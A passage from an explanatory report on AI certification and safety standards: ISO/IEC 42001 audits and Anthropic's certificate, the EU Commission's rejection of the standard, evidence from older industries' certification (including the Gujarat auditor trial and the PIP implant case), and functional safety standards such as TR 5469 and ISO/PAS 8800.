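The certificate is valid for three years, with a shorter surveillance audit in each of the first two. Sigman reports that these audits concentrate on clauses 8 to 10, which deal with operation, evaluation and improvement, and on a sample of the Annex A controls. The auditor also looks at complaints, changes since the last visit and how the firm advertises its certificate. A full audit is due before the three years are up. Between visits, the firm must report anything that may affect its ability to meet the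 standard. The examples in the rules include new owners, the departure of key technical staff and major changes to the management system, but not the release of a new model.

These rules do not require anyone to run the AI. The auditor at the hiring firm does not have to submit test applications to the ranking tool, compare its results for men and women, or repeat any of the firm's own tests. The list of audit methods is open-ended, so an auditor could ask to watch a test, but would still be judging whether the firm follows its procedure. If the firm follows a poor procedure that fits its risk assessment, the auditor has little to object to.

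Audit quality also depends on the auditors, and people with experience in this field are scarce. Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor needs four years of work in information technology or data protection, but only one year related to AI. A lead auditor should have taken part in at least three audits under ISO/IEC 42001, but for up to two years after the year of publication, three audits of information security systems are accepted instead. Standards bodies presumably made this exception because too few audits of AI management systems had taken place for anyone to qualify otherwise.

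### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced on 13 January 2025 that it had obtained an accredited certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. Schellman issued the certificate under accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States. Schellman carried out the original audit before the publication of ISO/IEC 42006, which sets specific rules for AI auditors.

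Anthropic described the certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. It listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's key elements. An auditor under this standard examines whether the company has arrangements for testing and monitoring and follows them, so the certificate does not mean that Schellman verified how Claude behaves.

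The announcement does not state the certificate's scope. The scope should appear on the certificate itself, which Anthropic makes available through its online Trust Center. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public registry of certified companies, gives a listing date of 21 October 2025 but no scope or expiry date. An Anthropic support article includes ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials the company maintains, but the article is about commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API, and it refers users of the consumer plans to another page. The article therefore does not establish whether the certificate covers the consumer plans.

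A three-year certificate granted around January 2025 would run until about January 2028, provided that Anthropic passes its surveillance audits. Anthropic still referred to the certification in the July 2026 version of its Transparency Hub, a web page on how it meets its voluntary commitments. Anyone can check with Schellman, because a certifier must disclose on request whether a certificate is in force and what it covers. It may limit the answer only in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons.

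Other holders' statements show how much a certificate's scope matters. ServiceNow, a business software company, says in a footnote to its announcement that its certificate covers only its AI management system. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* refers customers to the certificate for the list of cloud services it covers, and states that using those services does not make customers certified. By contrast, IBM claims that its certificate validates that IBM Granite, a family of models, "aligns with internationally recognized best practices for safe and responsible AI", which readers could easily take as a statement about the models. Schellman audited IBM and AWS as well as Anthropic, so buyers who compare these three certificates are relying on one firm's judgement.

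For a customer who is considering a particular Claude model, the inferences look like this.

| What the customer might conclude | Does the certificate support it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has an AI policy, assigned responsibilities and a procedure for assessing risks and impacts | Yes, within the scope |
| Anthropic was following its procedures when the auditors came | Yes, as far as the sample showed |
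| This product falls under the certified management system | Only if the scope on the certificate includes it |
| This model went through the same procedures | Probably, if it is within the scope, but an auditor may never have looked at its records |
| This model is accurate, unbiased or hard to misuse | No |
| This model is safer than one from a company without a certificate | No |
| The customer's own product, built on Claude, is certified | No |
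| Anthropic complies with the EU's AI Act | No, a certification audit is not an audit of legal compliance |

The first two rows have some value to customers, who would find it hard to discover from outside whether a company does what its policies promise. But customers learn only that the auditors were satisfied, because the audit report goes to the certified company and is normally confidential. IBM said that its certification took less than three months and found no failures to meet the standard, which it considers a sign of mature governance. The result could also mean that a large company with other ISO certificates finds this one easy to get, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the report.

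The bottom half of the table follows from the standards. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and the client may not use the certifier's mark in any way that suggests a product has passed. Certifiers must carry insurance or something equivalent, but a note states that this is unrelated to product liability. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2024), issued under the older information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, warns readers not to take it as a guarantee that the organisation cannot suffer a security breach. Certified AI companies can also have incidents, and Anthropic reported some in 2026.

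Evidence about a model has to come from other sources. Anthropic's Transparency Hub separately lists system cards with test results for each new model family, risk reports issued every three to six months, and evaluations by outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

### Who gets certified, and at what cost

Most of the evidence on uptake comes from firms that sell audits. Sigman wrote in May 2025 that demand that year would at least match the rise seen in 2024, and Schellman said in January 2026 that interest had surged over the previous year. Neither gives a count of certificates to compare with the nearly 40,000 for ISO/IEC 27001 in 2017. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, an unsigned online guide, predicts that certification will become a normal condition of purchase in regulated sectors during 2026 and 2027, but provides no supporting data.

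The reasons for getting certified are better documented. Microsoft requires a certificate from some suppliers whose use of AI it considers high-risk, and Sigman names this among the main sources of demand. One large buyer can lead hundreds of companies to adopt a voluntary standard they might otherwise have ignored. The requirement also gives suppliers a motive to treat the certificate as the goal and seek the narrowest scope the buyer will accept.

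By Sigman's figures, the two stages of a first audit take six to seventeen working days in total, and a larger team would use more auditor-days. The fee is only part of the cost. The AIQI Consortium points out that audit time excludes the substantial time a company spends preparing. Companies already certified to ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 27001 have an advantage because the standards share a structure and much of the paperwork, and a certifier may combine the audits. A company new to these standards has to set up regular reviews and formal risk management from scratch.

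Sigman also describes confusion about what counts as a certificate. Before the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 was out, one organisation claimed to be the first in the world certified against it. To be accredited, a certifier must let the accreditation body watch it conduct an audit, and it repeats the process each year.

### Why the Commission turned the standard down

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a quality management system that covers thirteen subjects, including design control, testing, data management and the reporting of serious incidents. The European Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could give a presumption of conformity with Article 17 and ruled that it was unsuitable, so a company cannot use a certificate to the standard for that purpose.

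The European Commission explained the decision in its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025. It said it had found "foundational differences" between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act in their concepts of risk and in the purposes of their management systems. The Commission did not elaborate, but the definitions make the first difference fairly clear. ISO's management system standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which ISO's general guidance on risk ties to an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the relevant harm is to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

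The hiring firm could reach different decisions depending on whether it measures risk to its financial objectives or harm to people. Suppose its tool handles 100,000 applications a year and wrongly rejects 300 older applicants whom a sound tool would have shortlisted. Rejected applicants seldom find out why, so the firm expects only two legal claims a year, at $50,000 each. Fixing the tool would cost $250,000 a year. Financially, the firm faces a risk of $100,000 a year, so leaving the tool as it is would be cheaper. But 300 applicants a year lose a fair chance of a job, whether or not they sue. The Act would require the firm to eliminate or reduce that risk through the system's design as far as is technically feasible, and would not allow it to weigh its savings against the applicants' rights.

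This example is a little unfair to ISO/IEC 42001. The firm's impact assessment should identify the 300 applicants, and the standard also requires the firm to consider its legal duties, which in most countries include a ban on age discrimination. A conscientious firm would set criteria that made the risk unacceptable, and the auditor would then hold it to them. But the firm still chooses the criteria, and a law meant to protect applicants from the firm can't reasonably leave that choice to it.

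The second difference is in the aim. Article 17 requires a management system to ensure that every high-risk system the provider sells complies with the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation manage AI responsibly and meet its own objectives. The company therefore chooses what its certificate covers, but the law determines which systems are high-risk. Certifying a different department does not change the legal position of an AI agent, which according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* depends on the field in which the agent works, the actions it takes and whose rights these affect.

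The Commission also has a general checklist for harmonised standards, and one of its criteria is that requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not the competence or resources of a business. That criterion can't be the whole reason ISO/IEC 42001 is ruled out, because Article 17 is itself about how a business organises its work, so any standard written for it must set requirements for the provider. The objection was to this particular management system, and the European committee has written another, EN 18286, which Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* dates to summer 2026.

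A certified company can reuse its records, its internal audits and many of its procedures when it works to comply with the Act. But it gets no legal credit for the certificate under Article 17 and has to show its compliance separately.

### The case for auditing the organisation

The best argument for ISO/IEC 42001 is that a supplier's procedures may be the only thing stable enough to audit. A supplier may change an AI product every week but keep the same release procedure for years. If an auditor establishes that the supplier tests every version before release and withdraws the bad ones, that is evidence about future versions, which no product test can provide.

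The AIQI Consortium acknowledges that no widely adopted standard fully addresses how to keep a model's performance consistent when a company retrains it. Without one, an outside body has no agreed method for deciding whether an earlier test result still holds after retraining. It can at least check whether the company is monitoring the model's performance.

In stage 2 of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, the auditor largely compares what a company does with what it promised to do, so certification is in effect self-regulation with an outside check. This also gives people who believe that good practice under self-regulation is enough a reason to accept certification. The check may expose companies that only claim to follow good practice, and apart from the cost, it does little harm to those that sincerely follow it.

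The defence holds only as far as the controls persist, and at AI companies the controls change too. Anthropic published a new compliance framework in December 2025 and revised its main safety policy in February 2026, both within fourteen months of announcing its certificate. Such changes may well be improvements, but an auditor who checks a company against its own policies will also find that it conforms after it weakens a policy, as long as the new version still meets the standard's general requirements. Surveillance audits happen once a year, which is slow compared with weekly releases, although the company's internal checks are meant to run continuously.

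A company's first certificate can provide very little evidence that its controls will keep working over time. According to the AIQI Consortium, a newly formed company may be able to obtain one before it is fully operational, if it can show that suitable policies, procedures and structures exist. Such a company's controls have no track record, so a buyer would do well to ask how many surveillance audits a supplier has passed since its first certificate.

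Automated tests, like audits of the organisation, can keep pace with new versions of a product. A company can run them on every version, and an outside body could rerun a sample or set tests of its own. Audits and tests would work better together, because an audit can establish that nobody skipped the tests, and the test results show how the product performed. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires companies to define their tests, so a buyer could ask for the latest results along with the certificate.

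All this assumes that certified companies run their controls between audits. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have measured whether they do, but researchers have had decades to study the same question for quality and environmental management standards.

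## What certification achieved in older industries

Firms with a safety certificate usually have fewer accidents than firms without one, but certification may not be the cause. Safe firms may be more willing to apply because they have less to change, which economists call selection. Selection helps buyers, who can use the certificate to find firms that were already safe. A regulator considering compulsory certification needs to know how certification itself affects accidents, because a certificate that every firm holds no longer identifies the safer ones.

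### Safer firms, or firms made safer

Researchers try to separate the effect of certification from selection by combining matching with difference-in-differences. Suppose that factories about to seek certification average 8 injuries a year, while other factories average 10. Some years later, the certified factories average 6 and the others 9.5. The certified factories have 37% fewer injuries than the others, but much of that gap existed before anyone applied. They also have 25% fewer than they used to, but injuries may have been falling everywhere. The researchers therefore look for uncertified factories that resembled the certified ones at the start and also averaged 8 injuries. If those factories now average 7.5, the estimated effect of certification is a 20% reduction, from 7.5 to 6.

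*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) also estimated a 20% reduction, in this case for OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work and the basis of today's ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, OHSAS 18001 requires processes and procedures but sets no level of performance. The researchers combined certification records from several of the world's largest certification bodies with Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data for individual American workplaces, covering 1995 to 2016. Certification reduced the total number of injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

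They also found that workplaces that later sought a certificate already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. Bureau Veritas, a certification body, reports that each additional injury case was associated with a 21% lower probability of adopting the standard. A buyer who chose a certified supplier therefore got one whose workplace was safer to begin with and had then improved.

This is the best evidence that a management system standard can change what happens in a workplace, but it comes from a small sample. The certification bodies supplied records of just over 1,300 American certifications, and BSI, which also sells certification, says the analysis included roughly 300 certified workplaces. Matching can only account for differences recorded in the data. If a firm hires a director who cares about safety, and the director both applies for a certificate and replaces dangerous machines,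 the estimated effect of certification includes the effect of replacing the machines. Employers also report their own injuries to the Bureau, and a manager who wants to keep a certificate may be tempted to leave some out.

ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, has a longer record. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted the standard were far less likely to go out of business afterwards than similar non-adopters. Among the survivors, adopters also grew faster in sales and employment. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

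Selection is harder to rule out here than in the injury study. A company that pays for certification expects to survive long enough to benefit, perhaps because a large customer has promised it orders. Those orders would help it survive whether or not its management system improved. The results also concern employers and their staff, so a buyer can't tell from them whether the adopters' products improved.

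Together the two studies suggest that a management system mainly improves what it directs managers to look at. A safety standard reduced injuries by a fifth, while a quality standard barely affected them. ISO/IEC 42001 covers many issues, from bias to security to effects on society, and a company could easily concentrate on the risks its customers ask about.

### Certified on paper

An average improvement can hide large differences between certificate holders. Aravind and Christmann (2011) studied these differences for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. They argued that a firm may want a certificate mainly to look good to outsiders, and so do just enough to pass the audit. They compared the environmental performance of facilities that had implemented the standard well, facilities that had implemented it poorly and facilities that had not adopted it. Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes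 the poor implementers as firms that had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their systems, and reports that their performance did not differ significantly from that of facilities without the standard.

Those poor implementers had certificates too, and a certificate doesn't show how well its holder has implemented the standard. Suppose half the certified factories in an industry take the standard seriously and cut their pollution by 20%, while the other half change nothing. A researcher would find an average reduction of 10% and could reasonably conclude that the standard works, but a customer who buys from one certified factory would have an even chance of choosing one that changed nothing.

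The lack of a significant difference does not prove that poor implementers gained nothing, since a small improvement can be hard to detect in noisy data. Better implementation also might not have reduced their pollution, because a well-run factory may both follow the standard properly and pollute less simply because it is well run. But the cause matters little to someone who relies on certificates, because the auditors had passed facilities that performed no better than uncertified ones.

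### Auditors who depend on their clients

A certifier may pass a poor implementer by honest mistake, or to keep a client who could go elsewhere next time. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of what happens when auditors no longer depend on their clients for repeat business.

The trial took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor every year to visit three times, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The rules included several safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their approval every two years, no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants reported paying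 about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the trial. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
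- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more, up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates in the air, but the engineers found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. For all pollutants together, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

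The change can't have come from using better auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where they worked under the new rules than at the plants that had hired them directly.

The plants under the new rules then began to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a change of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water gets no further treatment. The legal limit is 30. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

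The share of readings within the legal limit, however, rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all the reduction under honest audits came from the dirtiest plants, because those were the ones the regulator was likely to punish. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

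Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The trial also lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started to collude with the auditors over a longer period. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* describes how Gujarat's regulator took part from the start and approved the changes, so a reform of this kind is at least politically possible.

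Duflo and colleagues believe that the same conflict of interest exists in every market for third-party audits, and in every such market they know of, the audited party hires the auditor. They caution that the size of the effects may be specific to Gujarat. A large auditor with few competitors has more reputation to lose, but they note that in the United States this has not reliably kept auditors honest without a regulator watching.

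### The PIP breast implants

The auditors in Gujarat were supposed to take measurements, but the certifier of silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) could do most of its work on paper. PIP sold the implants with the European CE mark. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland had certified them while acting as a notified body, an organization that an EU country has designated to assess products under EU law.

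Under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, TÜV assessed PIP's quality system and examined the design file for the implants. It approved the quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In March 2004 it also certified the design, less than three weeks after PIP submitted it. The file specified a medical gel from the American supplier NuSil, but since October 2002 PIP had been filling implants with an unapproved gel. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation the same month, and a court later convicted its managers of fraud. Because the implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, the French health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution.

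The directive required TÜV to inspect the quality system periodically. It allowed surprise visits and tests but did not make them routine. TÜV announced its visits, and PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel whenever they knew an audit was coming. The commercial court in Toulon noted that TÜV had never taken an implant from the production line to analyse its contents.

TÜV's auditors visited PIP's purchasing department. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a decision of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, the records there showed that PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004. It made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from the database, but it had not falsified the NuSil figures. Anyone who compared the gel purchases with the number of implants would have seen that PIP must be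 filling them with something else, and a call to NuSil would have confirmed it.

Whether TÜV had a duty to make that comparison occupied the courts for more than a decade.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | TÜV is liable |
| July 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | TÜV was not at fault |
| February 2017 | Court of Justice of the European Union | No general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but a duty to act on signs of a problem |
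| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Overturns the 2015 ruling |
| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence, in a separate case | TÜV is liable |
| May 2021 | Appeal court, Paris | TÜV is liable, for September 2006 to April 2010 only |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation, on the Aix ruling of 2021 | Upholds the finding of fault and sends the remaining issues to Lyon |

The European ruling came from a German case brought by Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in 2008, later had them removed and claimed €40,000 from TÜV. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that a notified body's involvement is meant to protect the device's end users, but left the conditions for compensation to national law. If evidence indicates that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil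 its obligations. According to *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies*, by the law firm Jones Day (2019), the French court then required notified bodies in that situation to check the devices, check the records of raw material purchases, or make surprise visits.

A certifier that need not examine purchase records until it has a warning sign may never find a sign that is in those records. The French courts avoided this problem because TÜV's auditors had acknowledged checking the purchasing department. Having looked at the records, the auditors should have noticed that the gel was missing from them.

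TÜV argued that professional standards for auditors, including ISO 9001 and an earlier edition of ISO/IEC 17021, required only periodic audits and sampling unless the auditor knew of a problem. It also said that reconciling gel purchases with production was complicated, and that PIP's implants had shown no unusual rate of rupture until late 2009. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland stresses that its role was to verify procedures, not to test final products, and that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud. Both points are fair, but the statement omits that the Cour de cassation had upheld the finding of fault against TÜV the same day.

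Judging by their rupture rates, the implants appeared to perform like other makers' products for about seven years, so complaints from users would have been a poor way to discover the fraud.

The scope of the certificate also determined who could claim compensation. In 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence admitted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed a provisional €3,000 each for anxiety (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It rejected claims from another 6,205 because their documents did not show that they had received the model TÜV had certified. The 2023 ruling reopened the question of compensation because the appeal court had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two further French rulings from 2024 under which the certifier could be liable for failing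 to make inspections that might have revealed the defect.

The EU has since changed the rules. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to audit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices.

### How far the findings apply to AI

The conflict of interest carries over to AI most directly, because a company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also chooses and pays its auditor. Accreditation provides some supervision, but Gujarat's auditors needed official approval too, and many still filed false reports. An accreditation body or a large buyer could assign certifiers at random and pay them from a common pool, which would require no knowledge of AI.

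Repeating the auditors' work would be harder. The engineers in Gujarat could check a reading because everyone measured pollutants by the same procedure. A second auditor at an AI company could catch an invented finding by checking the same release records, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether the company's bias test was good enough. The objection that AI is too immature to standardise is a serious one here.

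The 20% reduction in injuries is a weak basis for predicting what ISO/IEC 42001 will do. When a worker loses a finger, the firm knows the same day, can usually find the cause and will be using much the same machine next year. An applicant whom a ranking tool wrongly rejects seldom finds out, and neither does the firm that sold the tool. A management system helps a firm correct the faults that people notice, so it probably achieves less where faults are hard to see. Frequent product changes add to the problem, because a lesson from one version may not apply to the next.

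Early AI certificates may well be informative if careful companies apply first. They will become less so as customers such as Microsoft demand certificates from their suppliers, because reluctant companies will then apply too, and some will implement the standard only on paper. The safer workplaces in the OHSAS study were already safer before any auditor arrived, which supporters of self-regulation could cite, but they improved further after certification, and in Gujarat false reporting was common until somebody independent repeated the measurements.

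PIP showed its auditors one product and sold another. An AI company could do the same without intending to deceive anyone, by updating its model after the audit. An auditor can compare software releases with test runs, which leave logs and use computing time, much as one can compare a manufacturer's purchases with its production. Finding 50 releases but records of only 30 test runs would be as clear a sign of a problem as the missing gel. AI is in one respect easier to check than an implant, because an assessor can often test an online product unannounced by signing up as an ordinary customer.

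Researchers could eventually study ISO/IEC 42001 as they studied OHSAS 18001. They would need counts of AI failures collected in the same way from certified and uncertified companies, but AI has no equivalent of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury survey.

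## Functional safety standards for AI in machines and vehicles

A manufacturer's management certificate gives little protection to someone who works next to a robot arm. If the control that should stop the arm fails, the arm can injure the worker within a second, too quickly for a management review to prevent it. Machine builders therefore also follow standards for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. These standards apply to the product itself and set maximum failure rates.

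### From hazard to evidence

*AI at work* describes IEC 61508 as the basic standard for functional safety in hardware and software. Other standards adapt it to particular industries. IEC 62061 adapts it for machinery, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that ISO 26262 does the same for road vehicles.

Suppose a company builds a robot that carries goods around a warehouse. Its engineers first list the hazards, such as the robot running into a worker, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each would be. Under IEC 61508, the preferred remedy is a design that is safe in itself, such as a robot too light and slow to hurt anyone, followed by protective devices and then information for users. Functional safety belongs to the second of these. The engineers might specify a safety function that stops the robot whenever a person comes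 within two metres of its path.

They then decide how reliable this function has to be. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function in frequent or continuous use, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 3 allows fewer than one in ten million hours. ISO 26262 has a similar scale for cars, from A to D. The level depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could prevent the accident. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a safety goal takes its level from the hazard it addresses, and every requirement derived from that goal inherits the level.

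Next the engineers divide the safety function into requirements for each part. The laser scanner has to detect an object the width of a leg, the software has to respond within a tenth of a second, and the brakes have to stop the robot within a metre. The engineers link each requirement to a piece of the design, the hardware or code that implements it, and a test. An assessor can then trace any hazard to the tests that cover it, or a piece of code to the requirement it serves.

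Engineers can calculate a failure rate for hardware from how often relays and sensors break. Software fails because somebody made a mistake, not because it wears out, so the standards prescribe methods for developing it. IEC 61508 lists techniques for specifying, designing, coding and testing software and grades them by safety integrity level (SIL), while ISO 26262 marks each method as highly recommended, recommended or neutral for each of its own levels. The assessor accepts proper use of the right methods as sufficient evidence, and nobody measures whether the software in a SIL 3 function fails less than once in ten million hours.

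### Why a learned component breaks the chain

If the company replaces the laser scanner with a camera and a neural network trained to recognise people, the hazard and the required reliability stay the same, but the engineers can no longer write a complete specification. The main international document on this problem is TR 5469, a technical report that ISO/IEC published in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged that year as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*. It gives the example of detecting every pedestrian on the road. That goal is easy to state, but a complete specification would have to define every form a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair.

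Training data take the place of the missing specification. The data may contain pictures of people in wheelchairs, and the network may have learned from them, but an assessor has no separate requirement about wheelchairs to trace to a part of the design.

An assessor can't review a neural network's logic, because although the software that runs the network is ordinary code, what it recognises depends on millions of numbers set by training. In conventional software, engineers usually give each hazard its own countermeasure and test it separately. With a network, adding training pictures of people on ladders to correct one weakness might also change how it responds to people who are kneeling. The usual measures of thorough testing, such as how many of a program's branches the tests have exercised, also lose much of their meaning, because a typical network has hardly any branches and a single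 picture runs nearly all of its code.

A network can also fail on inputs nobody anticipated, even when no part of it is broken. In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American accident investigators found that the car's system detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The system's designers had made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. ISO 21448, a companion to ISO 26262, covers hazards like this, where a system works as designed but the design is inadequate.

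*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads IEC 61508 as advising against AI at SIL 2 and above, because AI makes it harder to show that software is correct, understandable, predictable and testable. The entry is probably narrower, since its full title in TR 5469 is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which suggests the use of AI to repair faults. The committee is reviewing the entry. The 2022 paper also found that ISO 26262 was the only safety standard that allowed AI, and only because it did not mention AI. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska et al., 2026) compares the standards with five known limitations of neural networks, such as poor generalisation and lack of robustness, and lists none of them as covered by ISO 26262.

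### A person detector in TR 5469

TR 5469 contains a grid for classifying AI in safety-related systems. One axis is the usage level, which depends on what the AI does. The examples below apply the levels to the warehouse robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system and able to make its decisions | A network detects people and triggers the stop |
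| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no such decisions | A network checks whether the camera lens is dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool generates the stopping logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network slows the robot near people, so a laser scanner has to stop it less often |
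| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network reads parcel labels on a separate computer |

The other axis is the technology class. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology, such as a simple formula with hand-set coefficients, entirely under existing standards. For Class II, existing standards cover only part of the problem, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III, no adequate methods are known. One product can contain several classes. For example, the code libraries underneath a neural network may be Class I while the trained model is Class II or III.

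One of the worked examples in TR 5469 is a robot much like this one. Cameras send pictures to a neural network, which estimates the distance to everything in view. Conventional software turns the estimates into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close and, if so, stops the motor. The network is at usage level A1 because its output can trigger the stop, or fail to trigger it, without any human decision.

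To classify the network, the engineers consider properties such as robustness, verifiability and how well the network performs in places that differ from its training data. For verifiability, they have to decide what counts as a correct output, which inputs to test and when to stop testing. Suitable evidence includes test plans, independently reviewed results and stopping rules fixed in advance. In the example, the network falls into Class II because methods are available for every property.

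This is a lenient way to reach Class II, because a method can be available without being good enough. The example gives no accuracy figure, number of test pictures or SIL, so an assessor could not use it to reject a detector that misses one person in a hundred. Existing sensor standards may help a little. TR 5469 points to two that define person detection in measurable terms, for instance by requiring a certain number of pixels to return a value within a stated tolerance, whatever technology produces it.

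Developers also have a reason to place their AI at usage level D, where existing standards are enough for any AI. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that predicts how leaking hydrogen would spread and shows operators the result. A separate, conventional emergency shutdown provides the safety function, so the designers place the AI at level D. The separation is sound engineering, but operators who trust the predictions might intervene earlier or later than they would without them, which changes how often the shutdown has to act. TR 5469 gives this kind of change as its example of level C. Nobody can insist that the designers use level C, however, because a technical report contains no requirements.

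ISO and IEC are preparing a successor to TR 5469, the technical specification TS 22440, which will contain requirements. In the proposal, BSI explains that existing functional safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. ISO/IEC deleted the original single-document project in May 2024 and divided the work into parts. Part 1 sets requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system and for AI tools used in development. DIN started its own project on that part in February 2025. Part 3, a set of worked examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. Assessors therefore still had no agreed requirements to replace the examples in TR 5469 more than two years after it was published.

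### Two approaches for vehicles

The car industry moved faster. ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from 2024, covers AI in safety-related systems of production road vehicles, except mopeds (ISO, 2024). It extends ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system, while ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function and its conventional parts. ISO 21448 also applies to functions that use complex sensors such as cameras.

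Engineers pass safety requirements down from the vehicle to the AI system, as they would for any other part. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), they also derive requirements from the range of inputs the system should handle, from safety analyses and from weaknesses discovered in operation. If the AI system can't meet a requirement, perhaps because data on a rare situation is too scarce, the engineers have to revise the vehicle design. They might add a second type of sensor or restrict the conditions in which the function may operate.

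The developer still chooses most of the measures and thresholds. In June 2026 ISO began a technical report on methods and metrics for evaluating AI safety in vehicles (ISO). *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (Wang, 2026) describes what may be the same project, led jointly by Chinese and American experts. Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for automotive standards, says the project should turn general principles into measurable limits. Li cites a maximum of one failure in 10,000 operating hours for autonomous driving, which engineers would divide among the AI subsystems.

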